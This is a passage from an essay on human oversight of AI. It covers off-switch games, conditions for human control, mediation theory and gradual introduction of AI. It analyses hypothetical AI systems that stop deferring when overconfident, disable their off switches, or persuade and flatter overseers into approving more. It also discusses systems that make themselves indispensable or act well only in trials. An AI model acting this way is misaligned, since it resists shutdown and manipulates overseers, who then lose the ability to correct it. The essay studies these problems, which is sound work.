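These remedies try to protect the reviewer from a system that benefits from undermining her review. Another approach is to give the system an incentive to ask for a person's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it knows only as a range of estimates. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and let the person decide.

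The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person. If she knows what *U* is and approves the action only when it is good for her, the robot gains from waiting by:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The value of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because waiting removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

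*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice refuses 40 per cent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

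Rob defers because Alice's refusal is evidence that the booking would be bad by Rob's own objective. A system that is certain of its objective learns nothing from a refusal, so in the game it gains nothing by waiting even if the person never makes a mistake, and loses by waiting if she sometimes does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in general, that an agent is likely to resist if it treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference.

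### When the person makes mistakes or knows less

The gain from deferring shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth supposes that Alice's answer has a probability *ε* of being misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so Rob does better by not asking if *ε* is above about 1.2 per cent. By the same calculation, the less confident Rob would still ask as long as *ε* was below about 31 per cent.

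So deference depends on how much doubt the system has. An overconfident system will stop deferring in the cases where it most needs correction. Rob may still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but only if Rob can ignore what she says. Neth points out that this undermines much of the game's appeal. The game was meant to help designers who can't specify exactly what people want, but they would now have to give the system suitable beliefs about what people want, which may be just as hard.

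Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found this trade-off. If the robot's estimates form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², it gains from waiting when:

*σ*² × *s* > |*μ*| × *k*

Here *s* measures how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's real value, and *k* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain or she judges well, and more reason to act without her when it is confident, or to switch itself off if it expects the action to do harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of robot belief and human error.

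Deferring isn't always best for people, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot acting on its own estimate of her preferences can do better than one that always obeys. But if that estimate leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be little use for choosing what to propose.

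A system may also know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, but only the person knows which version of the operating system she has. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and the table shows the payoff from running the code in each case.

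| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A person with version 2.0 approves, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the assistant fully shares the person's aims and she is perfectly rational, it does better by sometimes acting without asking her.

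The example depends on the assistant not being able to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to someone who knows everything it knows. When the person knows only some of what the assistant knows, giving her more information can sometimes make the best assistant defer less. This makes oversight harder, because someone who sees only that the assistant acted without asking can't tell whether it was using private knowledge to help her or pursuing another goal.

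Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. In their game, the person's decision is the system's only source of information about what she wants. If the system had other sources, it might gain by disabling its off switch, consulting those sources and then deciding for itself.

### Obedience from a system that can change beliefs

The off-switch game protects people only if the system's objective is their benefit. Suppose instead that Rob's only objective is to earn commission, at 10 per booking. Booking without asking earns 10, while asking Alice first earns 6 on average if she approves 60 per cent of the time. The company could stop Rob from bypassing her by requiring her password for every booking, but Rob could still gain up to 4 on average by persuading her to approve more often. Stronger control therefore prevents one kind of harm but leaves the system with an incentive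 to influence the person overseeing it.

Even an assistant that serves Alice's preferences may gain by changing them. If Rob's proposal made her value the hotel 20 points more, the possible values would run from −20 to 80. She would approve 80 per cent of the time, and asking would be worth 32 instead of 18, at least by her new preferences. Neth notes this problem but sets it aside.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, bring influence into the definition of control. They consider a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could keep someone in the conversation by disobeying a request to stop, or by shaping the conversation so that the request never comes. They therefore set three conditions:

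- obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person asks
- vigilance: the person asks whenever, given what she knows, letting the system continue is expected to be worse for her than shutting it down
- caution: shutting the system down would not leave her worse off than an agreed neutral level.

The caution condition is included because a system could otherwise make itself indispensable, and then even a vigilant person would have no good reason to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions does the person no net harm in expectation.

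Testing only whether a system obeys can miss a large loss of control. Suppose a user would at first stop 90 of 100 harmful conversations with a chatbot, but after months of flattery stops only 30. The chatbot obeys every request to stop in both periods, yet the number of harmful conversations that continue rises from 10 to 70. For this reason, Carey and Everitt treat control as a joint property of the system and a particular person, which nobody can certify by testing the software alone.

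Their conditions still allow some manipulation. A system could influence a person's mood or preferences as long as it did enough good to make up for the harm. Their proposed method for meeting the conditions also requires knowing what is good for the person, and if developers knew that, they would have much less need for her instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan. They also examine methods that make a system indifferent to whether it receives a shutdown request. These methods can remove the system's incentive to influence the request, but they don't give it a reason to keep the person properly informed.

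### Does mediation theory have room for a mediator with aims?

Mediation theory uses the term "intentionality", which sounds like "aim". In phenomenology, it means the way a person's experience is directed at something in the world. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, explains that Verbeek extends the concept to technologies. A telescope, for example, helps to direct what its user sees. Verbeek also describes "hybrid intentionality", in which the human and technological parts can no longer be separated, as he thinks happens with pacemakers and antidepressants. Pavanini doubts that these differ in kind from older things such as medicinal infusions, which also alter the body.

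Technological intentionality describes how a tool directs someone's attention, which is different from working towards an outcome. A telescope stops influencing people when they stop looking through it, but a system with goals might try another way to influence them. An overseer of such a system therefore needs to know whether the influence would survive an attempt to remove it, which technological intentionality doesn't explain.

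Ihde's alterity relation doesn't fill this gap, because it describes how a user experiences a technology. People may treat a doll, one of Pavanini's examples, as somebody, although it has no goals. Conversely, a program that ranks job applicants could adapt to a recruiter's habits for months while the recruiter sees only a list.

Latour's approach is "symmetrical", meaning that it describes people and things in the same terms. This makes it convenient for studying AI, because it doesn't require settling whether a machine has a mind. But it also makes it easy to overlook the difference between a door-closer and an agent that looks for another door when one is shut. According to Pavanini, Verbeek rejects full symmetry and keeps people and technologies distinct to study experience from the person's side. This keeps attention on the user but doesn't help distinguish one technology from another.

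Mediation theory could account for a mediator with goals if it included a question about what happens when circumstances change. Gabriel and Ghazavi make a related point about values: calling a system compassionate is a claim about how it would act across many situations, including ones no one has observed. Saying that a system has a goal is the same kind of claim. If a hospital removes one influence and a different one appears with the same result, the staff have evidence of a goal, and they should map that result along with the ways the system reaches it. If the influence disappears and nothing replaces it, mapping the influences alone was enough.

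### Whose goals are they?

Some critics reject talk of AI acting on its own volition. They argue that people have attributed life and will to new machines since the Industrial Revolution because doing so is easier than understanding how the machines work. They say this habit also hides the people responsible, who are the executives who decide what to build and how fast, and the governments that pay for some of it, all for their own reasons. On this view, a small minority controls AI development and most people never had a say, so it is wrong to say that humanity has lost control of AI.

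Langdon Winner made an earlier version of this criticism. As van de Poel explains in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, Winner thought technology seems to develop by itself because people misunderstand it.

The critics are right that a system's goals don't excuse anyone. In the presentation model, somebody chose the agent's objective, let it write its proposals freely and gave the reviewer too little time. Blaming the agent would shield that person from responsibility, and blaming the reviewer would make her a moral crumple zone. But being responsible for a system doesn't mean being able to predict or direct what it does. A dog's owner may be liable for a bite without having chosen it, and treating the dog as a tool would be a poor way to prevent another bite.

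The model also applies to systems that have no will of their own, because it requires only that something selects the presentation most likely to succeed, and an ordinary search program can do that. An overseer can therefore plan for a system that adapts while a court holds its developer responsible. The critics' argument is a good reason to ask who set the objective and who profits from it, but it doesn't show that the developers can keep the system within its limits.

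### Introducing a system that may change

Van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, sorts views of technology into three perspectives. In the first, held by Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, technology is an autonomous force that determines what happens to society. Claims that AI will inevitably take over or bring progress fit this perspective. In the second, technology is a human product that people can shape according to their values. In the third, which van de Poel prefers, technology and society evolve together and neither fully determines the other.

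Human control fits most easily with the view of technology as a human product, and van de Poel cites work on meaningful human control as an example of that view. He also finds the view, to varying degrees, in Ihde and Verbeek. He thinks it has helped to improve AI but can lead people to overestimate how far they can steer AI. Competition between countries makes AI hard to control, and systems that learn from their surroundings can behave in ways nobody predicted. People's values may also change along with the technology.

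The co-evolutionary view leads to a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is very hard. To deal with this, Van de Poel proposes introducing AI gradually, through small, guided experiments that leave time to learn and adapt, much as doctors test a new drug before prescribing it widely.

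The comparison with medicine is helpful but incomplete, because an adaptive system, unlike a drug, may behave well in a small trial and differently once it has more access or a less attentive reviewer. Testers could partly allow for this by letting the agent choose how to present planted harmful proposals, instead of choosing for it. In the presentation model, they would find the 64 per cent that ordinary tests miss, provided the agent used the same ability in the trial as later.

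Introducing an agent gradually also helps only if the hospital can still go back to working without it. If the agent takes over scheduling surgery and staff forget how to do it by hand, switching the agent off could itself harm patients, and the system would no longer meet Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. The hospital should therefore keep a working manual schedule, and practise using it, for as long as it may need to stop the agent.
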